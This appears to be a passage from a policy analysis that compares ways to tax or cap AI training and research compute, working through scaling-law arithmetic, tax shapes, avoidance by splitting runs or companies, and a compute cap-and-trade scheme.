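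Small shifts need even less extra compute. The blog Educating Silicon, using the same refit, calculates that a model with three-quarters of the ideal parameters needs only 3% more compute. A parameter tax worth an eighth of the chip bill would be enough to make that reduction worthwhile. But a model with a fifth of the ideal parameters needs 15 times the compute and 77 times the data. In the other direction, even a thousand times the ideal parameters would not bring the data requirement much below 16% of the ideal.

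The two swaps also differ in how they affect the cost of running a model after training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) explains that training a smaller model on more data saves money overall if the model serves enough requests, so a parameter tax pushes developers towards a choice many were already making. A data tax pushes them towards larger models, which cost more each time someone uses them. That added cost is a real deterrent to the swap for a company with millions of customers, but less of one for a lab that keeps its model for its own research.

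A tax on parameters alone or data alone can be arbitrary, charging very different amounts for models trained with the same compute. DeepMind (2022) trained Gopher and Chinchilla with equal compute, but Gopher had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. A parameter tax would therefore charge Gopher, the weaker model, four times as much as Chinchilla, while a data tax would charge Chinchilla nearly five times as much as Gopher.

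### Narrow models

The skin-cancer classifier has 9,000 bytes of data per parameter, compared with about 80 for a language model at the 20-to-1 ratio. Genomic and imaging models tend to have similarly high ratios of data to parameters, so they would do badly under a data fee, as Sammet and Wale warned, but a parameter tax would have little effect on them.

A parameter tax also misses some of the computation in imaging, because the compute of a convolutional network depends heavily on image size, as Erben and colleagues note. Doubling the width and height of every scan roughly quadruples the computation but does not change the tax. This is useful if the tax is meant to protect medical research, but it is an error if the tax is meant to track compute.

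Other narrow fields have the opposite problem, so neither tax reliably favors narrow models. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that data is especially scarce in mathematics, code and languages with little written text. A team working on such a language would owe little under a data tax. But it might want extra parameters to make up for the missing text, in which case it would do worse under a parameter tax.

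### What counts as a parameter

A parameter tax on a mixture-of-experts model has to specify whether it covers all parameters or only the active ones. *DeepSeek-V4*, the Chinese company DeepSeek's 2026 technical report, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for its larger model, V4-Pro, of which only 49 billion are active. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the training data as 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for the smaller V4-Flash. The compute figures here use active parameters, as Erben and colleagues recommend, and the taxes use the same rates as before.

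| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute | Tax on total | Tax on active | Tax on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.4 million | $200,000 | $25 million |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $25 million | $750,000 | $25 million |

A tax on total parameters would charge V4-Pro more than the 10^26 run, which uses ten times as much compute as V4-Pro. A tax on active parameters would charge V4-Pro less than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which took about a twelfth as much compute. A tax on data would charge V4-Pro and V4-Flash almost the same amount.

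Active parameters are the better choice for a rule meant to follow compute, but even that count can be ambiguous. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports two active-parameter counts for one model, 8 billion and 16 billion, and performance on par with V4-Pro's base model. Counting total parameters would not necessarily drive developers away from mixtures of experts. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) ran more than 280 experiments on small models and found that mixtures of experts can make better use of a fixed amount of memory, which must hold every parameter, active or not.

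The choice between counting total and active parameters affects whether a model seems to follow the 20-to-1 rule. According to the figures in Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter*, DeepSeek-V3 has 22 training tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter.

### What counts as data

Repeated passes over the data create the same problem for a data tax. One of the Commission's eight models has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over. The Commission counts that as about 10 trillion tokens when it estimates compute. A tax of 77 cents per million tokens would be $7.7 million if it applied to all tokens processed, and $47,000 if it applied only to distinct tokens. The chip cost of the run was roughly $210,000.

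A tax on distinct tokens encourages repetition, and repetition works only up to a point. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, for up to 16 passes, and added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version,

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + k·R·N/U

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and k is a constant fitted to the results. More passes shrink the data penalty but enlarge the last term, which stands for overfitting: the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Larger models overfit faster.

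With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes beat a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten. So if a charge on data left a developer short of text, the developer would repeat it a few times and then use any further compute to add parameters. Better training techniques make this way of avoiding the charge more effective. Strong weight decay, which keeps parameters close to zero, cut the fitted overfitting constant by about 70%.

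Synthetic data, which is text written by other models, may go untaxed if the law covers only human writing. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table of models with downloadable weights, lists more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens among the 17 trillion used to train Arcee's Trinity Large. It also lists Baguettotron, a 321-million-parameter model whose 200 billion training tokens were all synthetic and were generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

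The compute behind such text is also awkward to count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer assessing whether a model belongs in the strictest category must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples it throws away. It can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data and the compute used to train a larger "parent" model that it distils into a smaller one. A parameter tax has the same gap, since the small model's developer pays nothing for the parent's parameters.

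### An OPEC for training data

In 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed slowing AGI research by making data expensive. The writer wanted a cartel with the kind of power over text that OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, had over oil during the embargo of 1973, when prices quadrupled. Companies would have to pay for whatever they trained language models on. Stronger data protection laws would also let people sue over "any remote connection" between a chatbot's output and something they had written or uploaded. Companies would then have to look for cleverer methods that needed less data, which would give safety researchers more time.

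The proposal doesn't set a price. If the cartel charged by the token, the square-root result would apply, and small developers would pay more relative to their chip bills. If the price started at 77 cents per million tokens and then quadrupled, the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model would owe $6.1 million, about 50 times its chip bill, while the developer of the 10^26 run would owe 40% of its chip bill. The proposal at least wouldn't affect medical imaging, because it covers only language models. The right to sue is probably worse for small firms than the price, since the cost of defending a lawsuit doesn't shrink with the size of the model.

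The cartel probably wouldn't cause much delay either. A developer who halves its data needs 22% more compute to reach the same loss. Erben and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows four- to five-fold a year, so a 22% increase takes about seven weeks. By Educating Silicon's figures, cutting data by 71% takes ten times the parameters and 2.9 times the compute, or roughly eight months' growth. Larger models would also cost more to run, so the true delay might be longer, but a price high enough to cause it would have shut out small developers well before then.

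### Does it matter which ingredient is scarce?

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Chinchilla refit, had already argued against this kind of policy in December 2022, during the artists' protests over AI images. Some people worried about AI risk wanted to join the artists in campaigning for stricter copyright because they thought any delay was good. Barnett agreed that delay could be valuable, but objected that AI development draws on compute, data and better algorithms, so blocking one lets the others keep advancing. If the block were later lifted, progress could come in a sudden jump.

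He thought it mattered more that developers short of data would build a different kind of AI from developers short of compute, and that some kinds are easier to align than others. He suggested that if copyright law limited developers to works in the public domain, talking to the resulting model might be like talking to someone from 95 years ago. Researchers might also lose access to data that would help with alignment, and a bad regime could be hard to replace.

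The scaling law supports part of this. Expensive data leads developers to train larger models on less text, whereas expensive compute leads them to reduce both model size and training text. But the formula doesn't indicate which of these models would be safer, and Barnett showed only that the model trained on less text could be harder to align, not that it would be. His worry about losing useful data is more concrete. A flat price per token gives developers a reason to drop the text that adds least to performance, which may not be the dangerous text.

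One commenter, who had organised climate protests, thought Barnett was dismissing potential allies too early. The commenter argued that campaigners against AI would grow in number regardless, and would push through worse laws if nobody brought them better ones. The commenter suggested showing them a decent proposal and seeing how many would support it. Barnett allowed an exception to his view if very powerful AI was less than five years away, because there might then be little else to do but help such groups pass poorly designed rules.

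## Taxes that rise faster than model size

Unlike a linear tax, a convex tax can be ruinous for the largest training runs alone, because larger runs pay a larger multiple of their chip bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recommended a convex tax in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* (2023). Sammet and Wale considered one in their appendix the same year but kept the linear tax.

### The case for a steep tax on training

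Mowshowitz was responding to Brian Slesinsky, who had proposed a small tax on API calls (the requests that other programs send to a language model) to discourage people from leaving models to run unsupervised in a loop. Mowshowitz thought the tax would make things worse, because a fixed charge per call gives people a reason to train the most powerful model they can instead of calling a smaller one many times. The tax would also not cover training, and he saw far more danger in training ever-larger models than in each later call.

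He therefore wanted to tax training runs, ideally at rates that rise faster than model size, compute and data. This would give people a reason to use smaller, less dangerous models for everyday work. He also expected a training tax to be easier to enforce, because training runs are easier to find than individual calls, and an inspector who finds a model in use can always ask whether anyone paid the tax on it.

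Mowshowitz gave no formula. The simplest one that uses all three of his quantities multiplies them together, and because C ≈ 6ND,

N × D × C ≈ C²/6

so even a flat rate on that product is a quadratic tax on compute.

In their appendix, Sammet and Wale consider replacing f(x) = x with x² or e^x for parameters, data or both. They think a steep curve could make certain sizes of model prohibitively expensive while smaller models were taxed almost nothing. But they worry that regulators would need to know much more precisely how large a dangerous model is, and that a curved tax would be harder to enforce than a linear one.

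### The same billion dollars, squared

Sammet and Wale set their linear rate so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 TB of text owes $1 billion. Parameters times data comes to about 7.9 × 10^24 for that model. A quadratic tax through the same point is

Tax = $1 billion × (P · D / 7.9 × 10^24)²

For the 7-billion-parameter language model, P · D is 5.6 × 10^22, or 0.71% of the reference value. The linear tax is therefore 0.71% of $1 billion, or $7.1 million. The quadratic tax is 0.71% of the linear tax, or about $51,000.

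The table also includes a milder version that squares the parameters but leaves the data linear. The multiples are of each run's chip bill.

| Run | Linear | Parameters squared | Both squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer classifier | $0.73 | under 1 cent | under 1 cent |
| 7-billion-parameter language model | $7.1 million (61×) | $280,000 (2.4×) | $51,000 (0.43×) |
| 10^25 run | $850 million (61×) | $1.4 billion (100×) | $720 million (52×) |
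| 10^26 run | $8.5 billion (61×) | $44 billion (320×) | $72 billion (520×) |

Sammet and Wale wrote that a convex tax might not harm smaller models "in the slightest". That is true of the classifier, but another $51,000 would be a noticeable expense for a university group that spent $120,000 on chips. The group could still train the model, which it could not do under the linear tax.

The quadratic tax depends heavily on the reference point, since it is lower than the linear tax for runs below that point and higher for runs above it. Replacing the mistaken 45 TB with the 1.2 TB of text that GPT-3 processed lowers the reference value by a factor of 37.5, which raises the linear tax 37.5-fold and the quadratic tax 1,400-fold. The quadratic tax would then be $71 million on the small language model and $100 trillion on the 10^26 run. A regulator would do better to choose the tax on the largest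 run first. If the quadratic tax on the 10^26 run were $8.5 billion, the same as the linear tax at the published rate, the tax on the small language model would be $6,000, or 5% of its chip bill.

A quadratic tax also partly answers the objection that the danger comes from the frontier and not from the total amount of training. Under the linear tax, the developers of 1,200 copies of the 7-billion-parameter run would together owe as much as one frontier developer. Under the quadratic tax, they would together owe $60 million, against $72 billion for the 10^26 run. But the tenth company to train a model of that size would still owe as much as the first, although it adds less to the danger.

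Small developers who adapt someone else's large model do badly under these taxes, because the charge for extra data depends on how far up the tax curve the model already is. If all the parameters count, a lab that adds 1 GB of medical text to a large model pays more than one that adds the same text to a small model.

| Model adapted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model | $890 | $13 |
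| 175-billion-parameter model, already trained on 45 TB | $22,000 | $44,000 |
| Model from the 10^26 run | $120,000 | $2 million |

The chip time for the last of these costs only about $1,900, so a quadratic tax would need a separate exemption for small amounts of further training.

### If a dangerous model needs half the parameters

Sammet and Wale's main argument for a linear tax is a thought experiment. A regulator works out that a dangerous model needs A parameters and sets the tax on it at $1 trillion, which nobody can pay. Then someone finds a way to build an equally dangerous model with A/2 parameters. A linear tax falls to $500 billion, which is still more than anyone can pay. A steep enough exponential tax might fall by a factor of a million, to $1 million, which the developer could easily pay.

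The factor of a million comes from how steep they imagined the curve to be. Taken literally, e^x is unusable as a tax on parameters, since e to the power of 7 billion is a number with three billion digits. A regulator would first have to divide the parameter count by some scale s:

Tax = K · e^(P/s)

Going from A to A/2 parameters divides this tax by e^(A/2s). For that to equal a million, A/2s has to be about 13.8, so s is about A/27.6. With the tax at A set to $1 trillion, the formula becomes

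Tax = 10^(12P/A) dollars

and each additional twelfth of A multiplies the charge by ten. To fall as fast between A and A/2, a power law would have to use roughly the twentieth power. But a regulator could also choose s = A, and then the tax at A/2 would be about $610 billion, higher than under the linear tax. Being exponential is not a problem in itself.

In the same example, a quadratic tax falls to $250 billion, which no developer could pay either. So the argument rules out the steep exponential but gives little reason to reject the quadratic.

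Sammet and Wale also objected that a convex tax leaves only a narrow band of sizes that are expensive but possible to train. This too depends on how steep the tax is. If the band runs from a charge of $1 million to one of $1 billion, with $1 trillion still due at A, the largest model in the band has 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest under the linear tax, 32 times as many under the quadratic tax, and only 1.5 times as many under the steep exponential. With the exponential, a regulator who misjudged the dangerous size by a factor of two could miss the band altogether.

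### How fast the dangerous size shrinks

The halving that Sammet and Wale described as unexpected progress is closer to routine. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured such progress across 29 open language models. For each model, they estimated how many parameters a model from a reference family would need to match its scores on five benchmarks, then divided that by the model's actual parameter count. The best ratio doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, released four months earlier. If the tax depended only on parameter count and Mistral were the model that owed $1 trillion, MiniCPM would owe $340 billion under a linear tax, $120 billion under a quadratic one and about $13,000 under the steep exponential.

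The trend does not hold for every capability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports tests of factual recall on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Among models of the same size, recall did not detectably improve over time, although reasoning scores did. If a model is dangerous because of the obscure facts it stores, the parameter count it needs may hardly shrink.

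A smaller model may also match a larger one partly because its developer used more data, and a tax on parameters times data charges for that. Training compute is therefore a better test of this tax, but the estimates vary widely:

- The usual starting point is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. It rests on data from 2012 to 2023.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the fall at about sixfold a year, or ninefold by a second method.
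- *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, fits a line through those that reached it with the least compute so far. The median line gives 16-fold a year and a weighted average gives 60-fold.
- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gets only 2.5-fold. His figure combines three estimates for training with one for the compute needed to run a model.

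In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the evidence and estimates progress at tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. He calls the evidence shoddy. Few developers publish their training compute, and models tuned to do well on benchmarks can make progress look faster than it is. As one example of progress, he cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scores far higher than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge with the same training compute, so a compute tax would be the same for both models.

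Some of the measured fall comes from small models trained to copy larger ones, because the usual compute figures leave out the larger model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Under a quadratic compute tax, the tax on the copy would be less than a thousandth of the tax on the original.

The table applies four of these rates for one year to a model first priced at $1 trillion. Size here means parameters times data, so it falls roughly in proportion to compute.

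| Fall in required compute over the year | Linear | Quadratic | Steep exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | $400 billion | $160 billion | $63,000 |
| 3-fold | $330 billion | $110 billion | $10,000 |
| 10-fold | $100 billion | $10 billion | $16 |
| 60-fold | $17 billion | $280 million | $1.60 |

The steep exponential fails within a year even at the slowest rate. The quadratic tax works at the slower rates, but at 60-fold a frontier company could simply pay it. At tenfold a year, the linear tax takes three years to fall to $1 billion and the quadratic tax takes a year and a half. A tax proportional to the p-th power of size falls to that level p times as fast as a linear one. A linear tax therefore delays the need to adjust the rate but doesn't remove it.

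### What adjustment does to small models

Sammet and Wale expected regulators to adjust the rate continuously. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a regulator would have to raise the linear rate tenfold each year, or the quadratic rate a hundredfold, to keep the tax on that capability constant. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, which helps. But a hundredfold increase every year would be hard to get through any legislature, so an automatic index is more realistic.

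Indexing gradually removes the protection for small runs. If the reference point fell tenfold a year, it would reach the size of the 7-billion-parameter run in a little over two years, and that run's developer would owe $1 billion under either shape. That would be reasonable if such a run could by then produce a model as capable as the one originally taxed $1 billion.

An index based on frontier models could raise the tax on small runs faster than their capabilities improve. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured progress comes from a few methods that help large runs more than small ones. Switching from an LSTM, an older design, to a modern transformer improved efficiency 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold, but that is far beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

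*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how the measured gain from new training methods can depend on scale. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its methods from the year before would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, so the gain appears to be about threefold. At the previous year's scale of 10^25 FLOP, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the new ones, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from the first kind of calculation. An index for taxing small developers would be better based on tests at their own scale.

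A legislature could also easily mistake a fall in running costs for a fall in training costs. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, but this is the cost of running a finished model, not of training one. Estimates of running costs also depend on the method. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that quality-adjusted prices only about halved in a year, and that the price per completed task stopped falling. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models but changed his price index by a factor of 1.6 a year. If a regulator indexed a quadratic tax to an equally unstable efficiency measure, the tax would change by a factor of 2.7.

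If training became efficient enough, no tax rate would help, because nobody would know whom to tax. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer GPU.

### Data added in portions

Sammet and Wale's other argument for linearity is that it stops developers from dodging tax by training on a little data at a time. Their formula already prevents this for any curve, provided that someone keeps a record. Developers pay only the difference in fees for each round, so the intermediate fees cancel if the parameter count stays the same:

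[Φ(D₁) − Φ(0)] + [Φ(D₂) − Φ(D₁)] + [Φ(D₃) − Φ(D₂)] = Φ(D₃) − Φ(0)

Suppose the developer of the 175-billion-parameter model adds its 45 TB of data in three equal portions. Under the quadratic tax, the developer pays $111 million for the first, $333 million for the second and $556 million for the third, for a total of $1 billion. If the tax office doesn't know about the earlier portions, it taxes each one as if it were the first and collects only $333 million in total. Under the linear tax, each portion costs $333 million regardless of earlier portions, so the tax office needs to know only the parameter count and the amount of new data.

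Under a linear tax with no allowance, the tax office therefore doesn't need to know the model's history, which helps when one company adapts a model that another trained years ago in a different country. With an allowance of $85 million, however, a tax office without records would grant it again for every portion, and a developer who divided the 45 TB into twelve portions would owe nothing. Sammet and Wale expect a real tax to have an allowance, so the tax office would need the records whether or not the tax is linear.

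The argument also applies only to f₂, the function for data. If f₂ is linear, a regulator can square the parameters and still charge for each portion separately. This is the milder tax in the first table, but it encourages developers to use fewer parameters and more data. In the earlier Chinchilla example, a developer who halved the parameters needed 2.6 times the data. That swap would cut this tax by 35% (0.5² × 2.6 = 0.65) and raise the chip bill by 30%, which saves money overall when the tax is many times the chip bill. Squaring both parameters and data removes the incentive, because the same swap would raise the tax by about 70%.

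### Splitting one run into several

The record protects against splitting one model's training over time. It doesn't help if a developer trains several separate models instead of one large one. If the tax on a run of size x is q·x^p, then k equal runs that add up to the same size owe

k × q(x/k)^p = k^(1−p) × q·x^p

so the developer pays k^(1−p) of the original charge. With p = 1 that is the full amount. With p = 2 it is 1/k. Squaring only the parameters corresponds to p = 1.5 if each run keeps the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

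| Shape | One 10^26 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 1) | $8.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Parameters squared (p = 1.5) | $44 billion | $14 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Both squared (p = 2) | $72 billion | $7.2 billion | $720 million |

The steep exponential gives the strongest incentive to split a large model into smaller ones. Two models with A/2 parameters each would owe $2 million together, while one model with A parameters would owe $1 trillion.

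A steeper tax curve gives small models more relief, but it also increases the reward for splitting a large run by the same factor. The tax as a multiple of the chip bill grows as x^(p−1), so the multiple is 100^(p−1) times lower for a run a hundred times smaller. Splitting a run into a hundred equal parts reduces the developer's total tax by that same factor.

Mowshowitz thought that people who tried to dodge a training tax would probably do so in ways we would prefer. That is true of splitting a training run unless the developer can combine the pieces into something close to the original model, because the tax is meant to steer developers towards weaker models. A developer who managed this with a hundred-way split would gain more than $71 billion. Taxing a company's total compute instead of each run would remove the gain from splitting within one company, though several companies could still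 divide the work among themselves.

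## A progressive tax and a cap on a company's research compute

Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes taxing all the compute a company uses for AI research in a year, so that dividing up a training run would not reduce the tax. Small developers would owe nothing, even if they adapted someone else's giant model. Most of the difficulties involve a handful of very large companies, which would have good reason to relabel their research, split up or move abroad.

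### Three limits on research

Calero is unsure whether slowing AI down will ever be desirable. He asks how governments should do it if they have to, for example because AI systems have begun to automate AI research faster than society can adapt. In his view, most new training methods come from experiments inside the large companies, and a limit on single training runs doesn't directly restrict those experiments. Research compute covers them, along with failed runs, synthetic data and the final training run of each released model. He proposes three limits:

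- a convex tax on a company's research compute, starting only above a level meant to spare small companies
- a hard cap on the company's research compute for the year, set above the taxed range
- a separate cap on the compute in any single training run

Without the cap on single runs, a company could put its whole year's research budget into one enormous model. That cap would also take effect sooner than the other two limits, because restricting experiments slows progress only in the medium to long term. Companies could earn a higher research cap by getting a safety case approved, which is a documented argument that they can manage faster progress safely.

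Calero gives no rates or thresholds. To put numbers on the tax, suppose the first 10^25 FLOP a year are free and the tax is

T = q(x − 10^25)²

where x is the company's research compute for the year. The constant q is set so that a company using 10^27 FLOP pays 10% of its chip bill. The first three rows of the table assume that developers use ten times as much compute for research as for their final run. The last row starts from a figure in Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, who put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at about $5 billion.

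| Company | Research compute in a year | Chip bill | Tax | Tax on the next dollar of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the 7-billion-parameter model | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | $1.2 million | $0 | 0 cents |
| Developer of the 10^25 run | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | $1.1 million (0.8%) | 2 cents |
| Developer of the 10^26 run | 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | $140 million (10%) | 20 cents |
| OpenAI in 2024 | about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP | $5 billion | $1.8 billion (37%) | 73 cents |

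Companies would gain almost nothing by staying just below the allowance, because one that exceeded it by 10% would owe only about $140.

Taxing a company's total compute for the year also solves the problem of adapting large models, because the tax depends only on the lab's own compute. The small lab that owed $2 million under the quadratic tax for adding 1 GB of medical text would owe nothing under this one. Repeated passes over the data and mixtures of experts need no special treatment, since the tax applies to the operations actually performed.

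Because the tax is annual and convex, it also gives companies a reason to spread their research over more years. A company that spread 10^27 FLOP of research evenly over two years would owe about $68 million in total, half what it would owe for doing the same research in one year. Under a tax on each training run, spreading the same runs over more years would not lower the total.

Narrow research does less well under the tax. A protein-modelling project with a $1 million chip bill would be untaxed at a small biotech company but would add about $200,000 to the tax of the developer in the third row. Calero opposes a ban on new data centres partly because it would hurt scientifically valuable, low-risk systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model. Yet his definition of research covers any computing that a company controls and whose outputs benefit its R&D in some way, with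 no exception for narrow work. Google DeepMind would probably be well into the taxed range.

### Gradual harms and sudden ones

Calero combines a tax with caps because he expects two kinds of harm. Some harms, such as strain on institutions that need time to adapt, should grow smoothly as research speeds up. A tax suits these because companies can keep the research they value most and drop the rest. Others, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of control over an AI system, may arrive suddenly once models reach a certain level of capability. A cap suits these because it limits compute directly. A government could forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP, but to prevent them with a tax, it would have to guess how much companies were willing to pay.

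The same uncertainty makes caps risky for industry. A government that sets a tax knows roughly what it will cost companies but not how much research they will give up. A cap fixes the maximum amount of research, but the government doesn't know what it will cost companies, and a cap set too low could do enormous damage. Calero also notes that the usual efficiency argument for taxes does not hold if the companies willing to pay most are the ones automating AI research, because a tax would then drive out harmless projects and leave the most worrying ones running.

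A fixed tax rate restrains companies less as AI becomes more valuable, because they will pay more to continue. Calero sees an advantage in this, since a tax lets some progress through gradually. A fixed cap, like the block on data that Barnett opposed, could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities once the government lifts it. But a government wouldn't want even gradual progress near a dangerous threshold, so he puts a hard cap above the taxed range.

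The argument for the cap is weaker if nobody knows where the danger begins. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP of research compute a year, on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling within that range then adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of having crossed it. Although the harm is sudden, the expected harm rises smoothly, which favours a tax by Calero's own test. His better argument for the cap is that it limits how fast capabilities can grow, so safety tests have time to catch a dangerous ability as it emerges. That argument depends heavily on the tests being good enough.

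Calero would handle unemployment separately, with a tax on running models that rises with their capability. The tax would be light for less capable models, which would help small developers, but he admits that capability is hard to measure. Companies could also avoid a high tax by running downloadable models on their own computers.

### How much research goes into the final run

Calero estimates that final training runs take about a tenth of research compute, so he thinks a limit on those runs alone would miss most of the activity. He acknowledges that the figure comes mainly from one company in one year. Epoch AI produced it by comparing reports of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024 with its own estimate of the cost of the final runs behind the models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025.

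Denain and Wu added two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, which had disclosed their research spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the research compute budget at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. These figures suggest that final runs are usually a minority of research spending, but three companies are too few to base a tax on.

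These are also shares of spending, but Calero would tax FLOP because he thinks companies could manipulate spending or chip-hours more easily. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If experiments used chips half as efficiently, a final run that took 10% of the money would account for 18% of the FLOP. The developer of the 10^26 run would then have used about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP for research instead of 10^27, and its tax would be $41 million instead of $140 million. A regulator that estimated research compute from the size of a finished model could therefore be badly wrong, and would need the company's own records.

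Even with the records, some uses are hard to classify. Synthetic data generation could count as research or as ordinary use of a model, and a company might use its models internally for something like accounting. An inspector could roughly check a company's research compute by subtracting the compute used to serve customers from the company's total. A dishonest company could inflate the customer figure, but Calero thinks it would have more trouble disguising a very large training run, which is another reason to cap such runs separately.

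### Splitting companies and slowing only the leaders

A tax on each company's total gives developers a reason to split the company instead of the run. If the developer of the 10^26 run divided its research equally among ten subsidiaries, they would owe $11 million between them instead of $140 million. A hundred subsidiaries would owe nothing, and each would also have its own research cap. Calero says the rule would have to prevent this or treat related companies as one. Independent companies that share their results would be harder to deal with. The cap on single runs would still apply to all of them, so they could not jointly train a larger model than the law allowed.

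Calero also warns that a cap on each company restrains only the leaders, so their competitors can catch up. The tax has a milder version of this effect. Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from what the leaders have already tried. If such a company put 22.6% of its research compute into final runs, which was MiniMax's share measured by spending, it could train a 10^26 FLOP model and owe $27 million, about a fifth of what the leader owed for a model of the same size. This is good for competition, but it makes some risks worse if more companies reach the frontier.

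*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities, with 15% as an example and independent auditors checking the figures. A percentage cap is simple but favours companies with many customers. Under a 15% cap, a company with $20 billion of compute could spend $3 billion on capabilities research, while a start-up with $20 million could spend only $3 million, even if it had no customers to use the rest. Small developers therefore need an exemption. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 27 would apply its percentage cap only to developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

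Limits on individual companies may not slow the field much, because ideas spread through published research and between competitors. Calero suggests that a cap on the whole field might be necessary. The government would then have to decide how much of the total each company could use.

### Tradable permits for running models

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi propose that a government divide a fixed total of compute among companies by giving them free permits each year. Companies that needed more could buy them from companies with permits to spare, and anyone could save unused permits for later. The scheme would cover only companies above a FLOP threshold, which they don't specify, and only inference (running trained models for customers). They leave out training because they think a cap on it would harm research, so even a 10^26 FLOP training run would need no permits.

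They model a company that chooses how much compute, x, to use. Its utility, or overall benefit, is

u = −x^(−k) − ax

The first term is the penalty for poor performance, which shrinks as the company uses more compute, and k determines how fast it shrinks. The second term is the cost, at a per FLOP. The company does best when the gain from one more FLOP equals its cost:

k·x^(−k−1) = a, so x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

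Now give the company free permits for F FLOP, which it can trade at a price of b each. It sells F − x permits, or buys them if that number is negative, and its utility becomes

u = −x^(−k) − ax + b(F − x)

Each FLOP now costs a + b, because using it also uses up a permit that the company could have sold. Its best choice falls to

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k = 1 and a and b are both 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

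The answer does not depend on F, so a linear tax of b per FLOP would reduce use by the same amount. The formula also gives a rough idea of how large a tax on research compute would need to be. If k is 0.15, roughly the exponent at which the removable loss in the Chinchilla scaling law falls with training compute, a charge of 20 cents per dollar of chip time, like the one on the developer of the 10^26 run, would cut use by about 15%. Halving use would take a charge of about $1.20 per dollar.

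The number of free permits determines whether the company gains. In the example with k = 1, it gains only if it receives permits for more than 8.3 units, or 83% of what it used before. With permits for 8 units, it would have some left to sell but would still be worse off than with no scheme.

The proof assumes that F is fixed, but under the proposed allocation rule it depends on how much compute the company uses:

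F = O × (B/E) × C

O is the company's recent use, B is a benchmark for energy per FLOP, E is the company's own energy per FLOP, and C is an adjustment that can be set to 1. For a company at the benchmark, each extra FLOP eventually earns it one extra permit. If the company anticipates this and values future permits as much as present ones, the permit price cancels out and its use returns to (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), the same as without the scheme. A company more efficient than the benchmark would use more than that. To reduce total use, the government would have to tighten the benchmark or stop tying permits to recent use.

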